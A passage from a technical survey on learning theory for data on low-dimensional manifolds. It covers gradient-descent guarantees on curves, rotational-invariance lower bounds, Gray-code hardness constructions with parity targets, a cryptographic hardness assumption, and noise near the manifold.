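On a d-dimensional manifold with a density bounded above and below, a ball of radius r contains a share of the data of order r^d. If the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance, then α = 1/d and the error is n^(−1/(2+d)), which matches the earlier rate for nearest-neighbour regression. The rate depends on the intrinsic dimension even though the method never estimates d or looks for a manifold.

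## Analyses of gradient descent: what training finds

The theorems on network size show that a good network exists, and most theorems on sample complexity concern the empirical risk minimiser, but training may produce neither. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. The trained network depends on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. Few theorems bound its approximation, estimation and optimisation errors together, and most of those that do cover much simpler data than photographs.

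### Two curves on a sphere

Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, proposed a test case in which each of two classes lies on its own manifold on the unit sphere in D-dimensional space, and a fully connected ReLU network trains on randomly drawn labelled points. The aim is to prove that the trained network labels every point of both manifolds correctly, so that it makes no errors under any distribution on them. They proved this for two circles around a common axis. Wang, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, extended the result to almost any two closed curves that do not meet. Both results are for intrinsic dimension d = 1.

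Images of a heart rotating through a full circle at a fixed position and size form a closed curve in pixel space, and images of a rotating ellipse form another. Rescaling each image so that its squared pixel values add up to 1 puts both curves on the unit sphere. The requirement that no two points be more than 90 degrees apart always holds for images, because pixel values are never negative.

The difficulty depends on how the curves bend and how close they come to each other or to themselves. Wang and colleagues measure this with three quantities:

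- The curvature κ (unrelated to the earlier uses of κ) is the most that either curve bends away from a great circle, the straightest path on a sphere.
- The angle injectivity radius Δ is the smallest angle between two points that are far apart along the curves. "Far" means more than about 0.22/κ, and points on different curves always count as far apart. Δ is therefore at most the gap between the classes, and smaller still if a curve nearly touches itself.
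- The clover number counts near self-intersections. For the worst point on the curves, it is the number of short segments needed to cover everything that is close in angle but far along the curves.

A handwritten 1 looks almost the same upside down, so the curve traced by rotating it nearly returns to its starting point after half a turn. This makes Δ small and can raise the clover number. Together, κ and Δ play the role of the reach.

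The theorem also assumes that the curves have five derivatives, that the labels contain no noise, and that the density of examples lies between two positive limits, ρmin and ρmax. The depth L must then exceed a constant times each of the following:

| Source of difficulty | Lower limit on the depth L |
|---|---|
| Strands close together | (Δ√(1 + κ²))^(−C × clover number) |
| Long, strongly curved curves | exp(C′ × length × κ) |
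| Higher derivatives, length and small gaps | a polynomial of degree at most 36 |
| Uneven density, and D | Cμ log⁹(1/δ) log²⁴(Cμ D log(1/δ)) |

Here C and C′ are universal constants, and Cμ depends only on the density and on each class's share of the data. The number of examples must be at least L^10, and the width is of order L^99 log⁹(1/δ) log¹⁸(LD). Gradient descent on the squared loss then separates the two curves completely with probability at least 1 − δ. With the largest step size the theorem allows, this takes fewer than about L² steps.

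### Why training succeeds

The proof follows the network's error, its output minus the correct label, at every point of the curves. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output at x. It is the dot product of the gradients of the output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the weights barely move and this kernel stays almost constant. Each step then reduces the error at x by the step size times the average, over all examples x′, of Θ(x, x′) times the error at x′.

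This averaging only rescales certain patterns of error, called eigenfunctions, multiplying each by a number λ, its eigenvalue. With step size a, each training step multiplies each of these patterns by 1 − aλ. If aλ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the pattern remains after 50 steps, but if aλ is 0.0001, 99.5% remains. Training is therefore fast if the initial error consists mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues.

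For general curves, nobody has a formula for the eigenfunctions. The proof instead uses a certificate, a small function g that the kernel maps approximately to the initial error. The part of the error along each eigenfunction is then the eigenvalue λ times the corresponding part of g, so a small g leaves little error along the slow directions. Because λ(1 − aλ)^k is at most 1/(a(k + 1)), the error after k steps is at most the size of g divided by a(k + 1).

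Depth makes a small certificate possible. In a wide network with random weights, each layer reduces the angle between two inputs, so a right angle shrinks to about 71 degrees after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. The kernel combines the angles from all the layers, and its peak at x = x′ narrows as layers are added. For inputs 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, the kernel given by Wang and colleagues' formula is about 85% of its peak value at a depth of 10, 45% at 100 and 27% at 1,000. It levels off near 25%, and subtracting a constant in the proof doesn't change what the network can fit.

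In a deep enough network, an example therefore mainly affects the stretch of curve around it. This stretch is nearly straight, so the kernel depends only on distance along it, and the eigenfunctions are waves. The lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. The label is constant on each curve, and the initial output of a wide, deep network is nearly constant there too, so almost all the initial error lies along the lowest-frequency waves. The rest of the proof bounds the interference from bends, from the other curve and from parts of a curve that loop back.

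Greater depth sharpens the kernel, while greater width reduces random variation from one set of starting weights to another.

### How weak is a logarithm?

D appears in this theorem only inside logarithms, but one of them is raised to the 24th power. For D = 4,096, with all constants set to 1, log²⁴ D is about 10^22. The network would need at least that many layers, about 10^221 examples and a width of about 10^2,218.

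When this term sets the depth, the number of examples required grows like (log D)^240. Doubling the resolution of the pictures raises D to 16,384 and multiplies that number by about 10^16, about as much as if it grew like D^27. The requirement grows more slowly than D only when D is above about 10^104. So the theorem shows that D need not appear in an exponent or even as a power, but in practice the bound is very sensitive to D. Wang and colleagues say that their rates are far from optimal.

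The result is also limited to data whose density has both an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound is necessary because the network must be right everywhere, including where examples are rare. Learning a smooth class boundary, as in the previous section, required only the upper bound. When the minimum density ρmin is below 1, Cμ contains the term ρmin^(−19). If this term dominates, halving ρmin multiplies the required depth by at least 500,000.

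The depth is also exponential in length times curvature. For a single circle on the sphere, this product is at most 2π, but for a curve that winds around many times it grows with the number of turns. The theorem requires a very deep network even for two very wavy curves on opposite sides of a plane, which a linear classifier could separate. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether any pair of curves requires a deep network.

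Requiring five derivatives is also a strong assumption for image data. Buchanan and colleagues note that even bounded curvature may be unrealistic for images with sharp edges.

### Manifolds with more than one dimension

Part of the argument already works for any d. Buchanan and colleagues prove that the initial kernel of a random network is close to a fixed formula on any d-dimensional manifold if the width is at least of order L d⁴ log⁴(LD). The certificate is still missing, but Wang and colleagues expect their method to extend to sufficiently regular manifolds, with a network size at best exponential in d.

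Two 2026 papers by Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer prove regression rates for manifolds of any dimension. In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, they note that it was previously unknown whether gradient descent could benefit from a manifold unless the network or the number of steps grew exponentially with the sample size. They prove a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), even when the examples depend on one another, as successive measurements do. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* achieves n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithmic factors for independent examples, and allows the data to lie slightly off the manifold. As noted earlier, a regression bound also gives a bound for classification.

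The method relies on an enormous random network. Each neuron after the first layer keeps only r randomly chosen connections, and the output weights start at zero. With enough neurons, the starting network already contains good approximations to all the small subnetworks the target requires. The relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and gradient descent mainly determines how to combine the subnetworks' outputs.

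The bound on the squared error is a constant times

(log n)^(4dL + D + 3) × n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The number of neurons per layer must grow faster than n^(8L r^(L−1) (D+1) + 10), where r is at least 4(s + D)² and L is at least log₂(s + D). For fixed D this is polynomial in n, but the degree is about 4 × 10^99 when D = 4,096 and s = 2. The logarithmic factor in the error bound is also very large. With d = 4, the smallest permitted depth of 13 and a constant of 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10^43,000. The target must also be smooth in all D coordinates, not just along the manifold.

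When the intrinsic dimension d is greater than 1, gradient descent provably reaches the rate with d in the exponent, but the logarithmic factor and the network size still depend on the ambient dimension D.

### Networks that learn features

In both approaches, the inner weights barely change. In practice, networks also learn features, meaning that their early layers adapt to the data. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data in Training Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives one sign of this. It shows that, for inputs built from K basic patterns for each of two classes, the stable rank of the trained filters (roughly the number of directions in which they are large) approaches 2K. This result describes the learned weights and does not establish how many examples training needs.

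Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, bound the number of examples. In their model, the label can be any fixed function of N hidden variables, each 1 or −1. The D coordinates form N clusters, one for each hidden variable, and every coordinate is a noisy reading of its cluster's variable. Genes may fit this model, since a few biological programs may control thousands of them.

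Let v be the sum over all coordinates of the squared mean signal. If every cluster contributes at least a fixed share of v, and v grows in proportion to D, the number of examples needed is of order

(D/v) log² D,

for a fixed N and a fixed error. D/v is then bounded, so D matters only through the logarithm.

Suppose that each coordinate copies its hidden variable but flips the sign with probability q. Then v = D(1 − 2q)², so D/v doesn't depend on D. It is 2.8 for q = 0.2 and 100 for q = 0.45. Adding coordinates doesn't make the task harder, because they also provide more evidence. With q = 0.2, a majority vote among 100 coordinates in a cluster gives the wrong value for the hidden variable less than once in ten million tries.

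The result changes if only a fixed number of coordinates carry signal, because v then stays constant and D/v grows like D. Cornacchia and Massoulié's main theorem excludes this case, and they note that earlier work on such weak signals found sample complexities linear in D. A second theorem, for clusters of equal size and a suitable labelling rule, allows v to be as small as about log⁴ D. At that limit, the number of examples the theorem shows to be sufficient again grows roughly in proportion to D.

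The training method is also simplified. It takes one large gradient step on the first layer, freezes that layer and then trains the second. The main theorem uses a polynomial in place of the ReLU, and the width grows like 2^N, so N has to be small. In the experiments, ordinary training behaved similarly. When the label was the product of three hidden variables and q was 0.2, the number of examples needed stayed almost constant once D was large enough. On gene-activity data from about 12,000 cells, the accuracy curves for 200 or more genes nearly coincided.

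In this result, the number of hidden variables that matter for the label stays small, but that number is not strictly the intrinsic dimension as defined here. The noise is independent in every coordinate, so with Gaussian noise the inputs fill all D dimensions.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs that are close to a flat subspace. The inputs have variance r² in each of d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in each of the others, and the target depends only on the signal. For kernel methods that use only the angles between inputs, including the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, the dimension that matters is

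max(d₀, D/r²).

The sample size needed to learn a polynomial of degree p is roughly this number raised to the power p. With D = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a quadratic target needs about a million examples when r² = 1 but only about 256 when r² = 64. If there were no noise outside the subspace, the sample size would not depend on D.

Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that a network whose first layer can adapt can approximate the target, and that the size it needs depends on d₀ but not on the noise. This approximation theorem doesn't show that training finds such a network. In their simulations, the test error of trained networks rose as the signal weakened, though more slowly than the kernel method's. The same pattern appeared when they added fine-grained noise to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

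Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, analysed training on Gaussian inputs with extra variance in one direction. The target depends only on z, the input's component along a single direction, which may differ from the high-variance one. How hard the target is for gradient descent to learn depends on its information exponent, the lowest degree above zero in its Hermite expansion. The exponent is 1 for z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

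When the data has equal variance in all directions, gradient descent needs about D^k examples for an information exponent k of at least 3. If the data has extra variance in one direction, nearly proportional to D, and that direction is closer to the target's than a random direction would be, slightly more than D³ examples are enough for any fixed k. Rescaling the gradient by the inverse of the data's covariance reduces this to slightly more than D. For D = 4,096 and k = 5, the three requirements are about 10^18, 7 × 10^10 and 4,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the extra variance is too small, or its direction is not close enough to the target's, gradient descent still needs about D^k examples, even with the rescaling.

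The training method must account for the unequal variance. A common version that keeps the weights at a fixed length can fail even with unlimited data and a perfectly aligned direction. A normalisation similar to batch normalisation solves the problem.

The best of these bounds still depends on D because the inputs vary in all D directions. Even when the extra variance along one direction equals D, the other D − 1 directions together contribute about half of the total variance.

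### Training that treats all rotations alike

A fully connected network uses an input only through dot products with its first-layer weights. If those weights start from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, applying the same rotation to all the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of the network's predictions unchanged, even though the rotation mixes the pixels. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because it depends on which pixels are neighbours.

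Ng showed in 2004 that when most features are irrelevant, any rotationally invariant method, including such a network, can need at least as many examples as there are features, up to a constant factor. Logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

To see why, suppose the target is the value of one pixel, and all pixels vary independently and equally. A rotationally invariant method can't favour single pixels over other directions, so it learns only the part of the target direction that lies in the span of its n examples. On average, this part accounts for n/D of the direction's squared length. With 1,000 examples and D = 4,096, about 76% of the target's variance remains unexplained.

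Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) use the same idea in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* to obtain a lower bound of order D². A method that performs equally well on a task and on every rotation of it must be able to learn all the rotated tasks. Specifying a rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million numbers.

These lower bounds require inputs that vary in all D directions. If the inputs lie in a fixed flat subspace of dimension 10, ten examples in general position span it, and no part of the target within the subspace remains unseen. Rotating the task also rotates the examples, so they still determine the subspace.

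This argument isn't enough, because a curved manifold may span all D directions even when d is 1. But a new input on a well-sampled manifold is close to an earlier example, and rotations preserve distances. Nearest-neighbour classification is rotationally invariant, yet its rate depends on d. The fully connected networks in Wang and colleagues' theorem are also rotationally invariant, and the theorem's sample requirement depends on D only through logarithms. A rotationally invariant method therefore doesn't necessarily need a number of examples proportional to D when the data lie on a fixed curve.

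The curve must stay fixed as D grows, however. If it lengthens to reach each of the D axes, and the labels near different axes are unrelated, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to D even though d = 1. Noise in every pixel also brings back some of the dependence on D. For the kernels that Ghorbani and colleagues studied, D/r² measures this effect. If the total noise has 100 times the variance of one signal direction, these kernels need about as many examples as they would in a space of at least 100 dimensions.

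## Hardness proofs: when a low-dimensional manifold is still hard to learn on

A curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but it can be long enough to pass near a large part of the D-dimensional cube. Kiani and colleagues use such a curve to prove that low intrinsic dimension and gentle bending are not enough to make neural networks easy to learn. The length of their curve grows exponentially with D. To learn certain small networks on it, methods that rely on approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent usually does, need exponentially many such averages. They also prove that learning is feasible on manifolds that a reasonable number of samples can cover.

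### Efficient learning and statistical queries

In this setting the target function is a network with unknown weights, and the learner has to reproduce its outputs. A class of networks is efficiently learnable on a given distribution of inputs if some algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of finding a function whose root mean squared error is at most ε, whichever network in the class is the target. The number of examples and the running time must be polynomial in D, 1/ε and 1/δ, so D^10 examples are acceptable but 2^D are not. The algorithm only has to work for one distribution, which its designer may know, so a hardness proof of this kind holds even for a learner that knows the exact shape of the manifold.

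A statistical query algorithm learns from averages over the whole data distribution instead of individual examples. In each query, it chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a set tolerance. Its query complexity is the number of queries it makes.

Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to a weight is an average over the data. One suitably rescaled query per weight is enough for a training step. In practice, the average is taken over a batch of examples, and a batch of a million gives a sampling error of about 0.001. The match is not exact, because sampling error is random, while the error in a query may be the worst one within the tolerance. Strictly, the lower bounds cover only training methods that succeed despite any error within the tolerance in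 their gradients.

### A curve through the corners of the cube

A Gray code lists all strings of k bits so that neighbours in the list differ in only one bit. For three bits, one such list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, and changing the first bit of the last string leads back to the start. Each string is a corner of a cube and each change follows an edge, so the list traces a closed path through all eight corners.

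This path has right-angled turns, where the reach is zero. Kiani and colleagues replace each turn with a quarter circle running from the middle of one edge to the middle of the next. Each circle has radius 1/2, and the reach of the whole curve is also 1/2. For D = 4,096, the curve passes 2^4,096 (about 10^1,233) corners, and its length is of the same order.

To get a larger reach R, the construction uses fewer bits and copies each one into 4R² coordinates. Changing a bit then moves the curve by 2R instead of 1, and the quarter circles have radius R. The table shows the result for D = 4,096.

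| Reach R | Coordinates per bit | Bits | Corners visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4,096 | 10^1,233 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,024 | 10^308 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 4 | 16 |

For a higher intrinsic dimension, d − 1 coordinates vary freely between 0 and 1 while the others follow the curve.

### A secret set of bits

The hard targets are parity functions. Each has a secret set of positions and equals 1 if a string has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity function by adding up the coordinates in the secret set and applying a zigzag function that is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd number. The zigzag takes about one ReLU neuron per turn, so the network needs at most about D neurons.

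Points on the curve are not exact bit strings, because at least one bit is always changing. But in the standard Gray code, the bits on the left rarely change. With 4,096 bits, any of the first 2,048 changes only once in every 2^2,048 corners. At a random point of the curve, these bits are almost certainly all exactly 0 or 1, and every pattern is about equally likely. The proof therefore places the secret set among them.

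Statistical queries fail on parities because a nearly correct guess is no better than a random one. Suppose the secret set has 1,000 positions and a learner knows 999 of them. Its prediction is wrong whenever the bit at the missing position is 1, which is half the time. For any two different nonzero strings, the labels under a randomly chosen parity behave like two independent coin flips. The average of any query is therefore almost the same for nearly every secret set, so each answer rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

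If the reach grows no faster than D^α for some α below 1/2, the number of queries must be at least of order

t² × 2^(c D^(1−2α)),

where t is the tolerance and c is a positive constant. For D = 4,096, a reach of 1/2 and a tolerance of 0.001, this is more than 10^600 queries. One corollary in the paper gives the number of corners as exponential in D itself for every α below 1/2, but the construction achieves this only when the reach stays constant.

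The inputs are uniform on the curve, so this result doesn't depend on uneven sampling, unlike the infinite VC dimension that arises without a density bound. The target is also not unusually rough, because moving a short distance along the curve changes its value by at most √2 times that distance.

Kiani and colleagues also trained networks on the curve with reach 1/2. The networks had 2 × D hidden neurons and saw fresh examples at every step, but they learned a random parity only when D was small. When the inputs came from a ten-dimensional sphere, networks reached a low test error with 1,000 training examples at every D they tried.

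### Few examples, too much computation

The theorem bounds the number of queries, not the number of examples. In arithmetic modulo 2, each labelled example gives one linear equation about which positions belong to the secret set. Slightly more than 2,048 examples almost always determine the set, and a computer can quickly solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. This is not a statistical query algorithm, because it works on individual examples and a few wrong labels would make it fail.

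No method can learn from many fewer examples. After 2,000 examples, the earlier labels determine the label of a new string only if that string is a sum of earlier ones, which happens with probability at most 2^(−48). Otherwise both labels are equally likely. The sample complexity therefore grows in proportion to D on this family of curves, although d is 1 and the reach is fixed, while only the work of a query-based learner grows exponentially.

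### Why the threshold is √D

The cube's diagonal has length √D, which is 64 for D = 4,096, and the smallest ball containing the cube has radius √D/2. A manifold whose reach is much larger than this radius cannot turn back on itself inside the cube, so it stays nearly flat there. Kiani and colleagues prove that its volume is then at most of order D^(d/2), as for a flat piece. So if the reach grows faster than √D, the volume is polynomial in D and their positive result applies.

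The learnable side of the threshold covers fewer manifolds than it seems to. According to *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026), a compact manifold without edges has a reach no larger than the radius of any ball that contains it, so its reach in the cube is at most √D/2. Only manifolds with edges, such as a straight line across the cube, can have a reach that grows faster than √D, and many of the theorems in earlier sections exclude them.

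Kiani and colleagues leave open whether learning is hard when the reach is a fixed fraction of √D. The Gray-code curve doesn't prove hardness in this case because its number of bits, D/(4R²), stays constant as D grows. But covering the cube with balls whose radius is a small enough fraction of √D still takes exponentially many balls, so a different curve in the cube might be exponentially long.

### Manifolds that samples can cover

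The positive result concerns a sequence of manifolds with fixed d and growing D. Kiani and colleagues call the sequence efficiently sampleable if a number of random samples polynomial in D and 1/ε is enough for all but a small share of the data to lie within ε of a sample. About V/ε^d samples are typically enough, up to logarithmic factors, so the sequence qualifies if the volume V is polynomial in D and the density is not too uneven. The blurred heart pictures qualify because V grows only like D² as their resolution rises.

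On such manifolds, ReLU networks are efficiently learnable if their depth is fixed and their width and weights are at most polynomial in D. The learner simply gives each new input the target's value at a nearby example. The proof bounds the error as follows:

1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix increases the distance by at most a factor equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
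3. The product of these factors over all layers is a Lipschitz constant Λ, so the target changes by at most Λ times the distance between two inputs.
4. If an example lies within ε/Λ of the new input, its value is wrong by at most ε.
5. A few inputs have no example that close, but the target's values are at most polynomial in D, so these inputs add little to the average error.

For example, a target might have one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, 4,096 inputs and weights no larger than 1. The factor is at most 4,096 for the first layer and 64 for the output, so Λ is at most 262,144. An error of 0.1 then requires an example within 4 × 10^(−7). On a four-dimensional manifold, this takes about 5 × 10^25 × V examples.

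The guarantee therefore still depends polynomially on D. In this case, the number of examples grows like D^6 if V stays fixed, and the exponent increases with d. Each additional hidden layer of the same width multiplies the number of examples by 4,096^4, or about 3 × 10^14, so the depth has to stay fixed. Unlike the positive results in the previous section, the proof also doesn't show whether gradient descent would learn the target.

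Some familiar geometric conditions are enough to make a manifold efficiently sampleable. One uses Ricci curvature, which describes how quickly volume grows around a point as measured from within the manifold. If this curvature is everywhere at least that of a d-dimensional sphere of fixed radius, with d at least 2, the manifold's volume is at most the sphere's. With negative curvature, volume can grow exponentially with distance, but it stays polynomial in D if the manifold's radius grows no faster than log D. The Gray-code curve satisfies neither condition, because a curve has no curvature when measured from within, however sharply it bends, and this one is exponentially long.

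### Volume in the other theorems

Theorems with only d in the exponent are consistent with the hardness result because they apply to a fixed manifold, whose volume is a constant. In Chen and colleagues' construction, the number of patches grows like V/τ^d, where V is the manifold's volume and τ is its reach. For the Gray-code curve with reach 1/2, this is more than 10^1,233 at D = 4,096 and more than 10^4,932 at D = 16,384. The constant in Liu and colleagues' theorem likewise includes the manifold's surface area.

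A low intrinsic dimension d and a large reach are not enough for a guarantee that stays useful as the ambient dimension D grows. The guarantee also needs a bound on the manifold's volume, or a direct assumption that a manageable number of samples covers the data. This requirement is easy to miss in a summary of a theorem. *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds* (2025), for instance, describes the required network size as depending only on d for compact manifolds with "bounded geometry", a condition that limits curvature and excludes narrow necks but does not limit total volume.

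However, some targets can still be easy to represent and identify when the volume is large. On the Gray-code curve, a network with about 2,000 neurons computes the parity, and about 2,000 examples identify it. The chart-based bounds are much larger because they cover every smooth target on the curve. But the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* notes that even if a network approximates the target efficiently, it may not be possible to recover that network from data.

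### The cryptographic version

The query bound requires no unproved assumption, but it does not cover methods such as Gaussian elimination. Kiani and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that covers every polynomial-time algorithm. This theorem assumes that a pseudorandom generator proposed by Oded Goldreich is secure.

The generator starts from a secret string of m random bits. For each output bit, it picks k positions at random and applies a fixed rule to the secret bits there. With k = 5, for example, the rule might add three of the bits to the product of the other two, modulo 2. The chosen positions and the rule are public. The assumption is that for every constant power s > 1, some fixed k and rule give m^s output bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from random ones. With s = 2, a secret of 1,000 bits would produce a million output bits.

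This becomes a learning problem when each input encodes k positions, its label is the corresponding output bit, and the network's weights store the secret string. A learner that could predict new labels could distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which nobody can predict. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved hardness this way for inputs that are random bit strings, and Kiani and colleagues transferred the result to the curve. Under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks of width D^a on the curve to a small enough error, for any fixed a > 0. The result again requires the reach to grow no faster than D^α for some α below 1/2.

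Known hardness results can even be stronger for data of low intrinsic dimension than for data that fill the space. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* describes the corresponding question for Gaussian inputs, which vary in all D directions, as having stayed open despite a long line of research.

Recent results in complexity theory bear on the assumption but do not refute it. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for n variables and some c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm also handles k-SAT for any fixed k, in time of order

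2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial.

Recovering the generator's secret string is a problem of this kind, with one variable per secret bit, because each output bit restricts only k secret bits. The new algorithm can therefore break the generator in less than 2^(cm) time for every c > 0, once m is large enough, but this is still far from polynomial time. If the logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent for a million secret bits is about 970,000 instead of a million. The assumption rules out only polynomial-time attacks, so the algorithm does not contradict it, though a stronger version that required 2^(cm) time would now be false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that 3-SAT may still require more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for every ε > 0.

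The proof that VP ≠ VNP, also from that autumn, gives attackers no new method. It shows that computing the permanent, a particular polynomial, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A proof that P = NP would break every pseudorandom generator, but the question was still open in early December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on Computational Complexity. These results do not appear to have led to an attack on Goldreich's generator, and the statistical query theorem would hold even if they had.

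### Between the two regimes

Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data belong to neither regime but to a heterogeneous one, in which the intrinsic dimension d varies from place to place. In Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, their estimates of d range from 125 for one type of clothing to 596 for another. They leave open whether networks are learnable in this regime.

Besides varying dimension, another difficulty is that the paper's estimates of d change with image resolution, while both of its main results keep d fixed as D grows. When the images grow from 144 to 784 pixels, D rises by a factor of 5.4. The average estimate of d rises from 30 to 97 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 40 to 299 for Fashion-MNIST. If d really grows with D, the sample count V/ε^d can grow exponentially even when V does not.

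Restricting the target networks might also avoid the hardness. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, note that networks with one hidden layer are efficiently learnable when the inputs are Gaussian and the weight matrix is non-degenerate, but prove negative results for deeper networks. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Hardness of Learning Under Symmetries* that building symmetry into the network does not by itself avoid the hardness.

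Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the manifold result or settled the case where reach is proportional to √D. The closest later work is *The Manifold-Index Model*, which explicitly assumes a maximum volume and a minimum reach, and gives a polynomial-time estimator for a regression problem. For a fixed, positive amount of noise, its upper and lower bounds on the error have matching exponents in the number of examples and in the volume, up to a logarithm, so the dependence on volume is inherent to that problem. The upper bound also contains a factor of D^(4/(d+4)), which is 64 for D = 4,096 and d = 4. The lower bound does not, so it is unknown whether this dependence on D is necessary.

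## Data near the manifold and inputs off it

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every input lies exactly on the manifold, and they bound the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data. But a camera adds noise to every pixel, which moves a picture off the manifold in thousands of directions. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can also do this on purpose.

### Noise smaller than the required accuracy

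Suppose noise can change the brightness of each pixel by up to δ. The possible noisy pictures form a thickened manifold, whose dimension and Minkowski dimension are both D because a point inside it can move a little in every direction. But Nagler and Langer point out that if ε is at least 3δ, covering it with balls of radius ε takes only about ε^(−d) balls, as it does for the original manifold. They measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel.

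The reason is that if we cover the manifold with balls of radius ε − δ and enlarge each ball by δ, the enlarged balls have radius ε and contain every noisy picture. Since ε − δ is at least two thirds of ε, the noise multiplies the number of balls by at most about 1.5^d, or 5 for d = 4. At radii well below δ, the balls also have to cover the thickness that the noise adds to the manifold, so halving the radius multiplies their number by about 2^D.

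Nagler and Langer's approximation theorem, which has the optimal rate, uses the covering number only at the scale ε^(1/s), where ε is the allowed error. The exponent therefore contains d as long as ε is at least about (3δ)^s. The table shows where this range ends for d = 4, with all constants set to 1.

| Noise per pixel, δ | Squared error, s = 1 | Examples, s = 1 | Squared error, s = 2 | Examples, s = 2 |
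|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1,400 | 0.008 | 15,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 1.9 million | 0.00007 | 230 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 1.4 billion | 0.0000008 | 1.5 trillion |

With noise of 0.1 and s = 1, the bound stops improving at the fast rate after about 1,400 examples. With noise of 0.01, few datasets are large enough to reach this limit. The true error may keep falling beyond the limit, because the bound also covers targets that vary with the noise, and many targets don't.

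### Targets that ignore the noise

Whether a noisy picture shows a heart or an ellipse usually depends only on the clean picture closest to it. Cloninger and Klock (2020), in *A deep network construction that adapts to intrinsic dimensionality beyond the domain*, study targets like this, which depend only on the point of the manifold nearest to the input. The inputs can lie off the manifold, at distances up to a fraction q < 1 of the local reach. For s ≤ 1, a network needs about ε^(−d/s) weights, and the empirical risk minimiser has a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithms, so the noise no longer limits the accuracy.

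D still affects both the number of weights and how much noise the data can have and stay inside the tube. In the number of weights, a factor of about D log D multiplies ε^(−d/s), whereas in Chen and colleagues' bound for data exactly on the manifold, D only adds separate terms. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel moves a picture by about 0.01 × √D, or 0.64 for D = 4,096, though only about 0.02 of this is along the manifold. The total must stay below the reach τ, so the noise per pixel must be less than about τ/√D. For the blurred heart pictures, this limit barely changes as the resolution rises, because doubling the resolution doubles both τ and √D.

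The network also has to be much larger if the noise comes close to the reach. If a point is halfway between a circle and its centre, a small sideways step moves its projection onto the circle twice as far. In general, the projection can stretch distances by a factor of 1/(1 − q), and the bound on the number of weights contains the factor (1 − q)^(−8d). For d = 4, this factor is about 29 at q = 0.1 but about four billion at q = 0.5.

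Nearest neighbours and kernel methods match the rate of networks when data lie exactly on a manifold, but Cloninger and Klock know of no such method that achieves that rate throughout a tube around the manifold. This may be an advantage of networks, although nobody has shown that the other methods fail there.

A second theorem in the paper does not require the data to lie on or near a manifold. If the target depends only on the distances to a few prototype pictures, the data can fill the whole cube, and about D log D × ε^(−1/s) weights are enough, up to a logarithm of 1/ε.

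### Targets that vary in every direction

Jiao and colleagues allow any smooth target and assume only that the data lie within some distance of a d-dimensional manifold. Their squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d′)), up to logarithms, where d′ is of order

d log(D/a)/a².

The proof can use any a between 0 and 1. A larger a reduces d′ but increases the factor (1 − a)^(−2s) that multiplies the error. The logarithm comes from a linear projection to d′ dimensions that nearly preserves distances, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

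The exponent therefore depends on D again, but only through log D. For D = 4,096, d = 4 and a = 0.5, with the constant set to 1, d′ is 144. For s = 1 and a million examples, the rate is 0.83, compared with 0.01 for data exactly on the manifold. Jiao and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can remove this effect of D. Nagler and Langer's theorem removes it for errors above the noise limit, but with constants that may be exponential in D.

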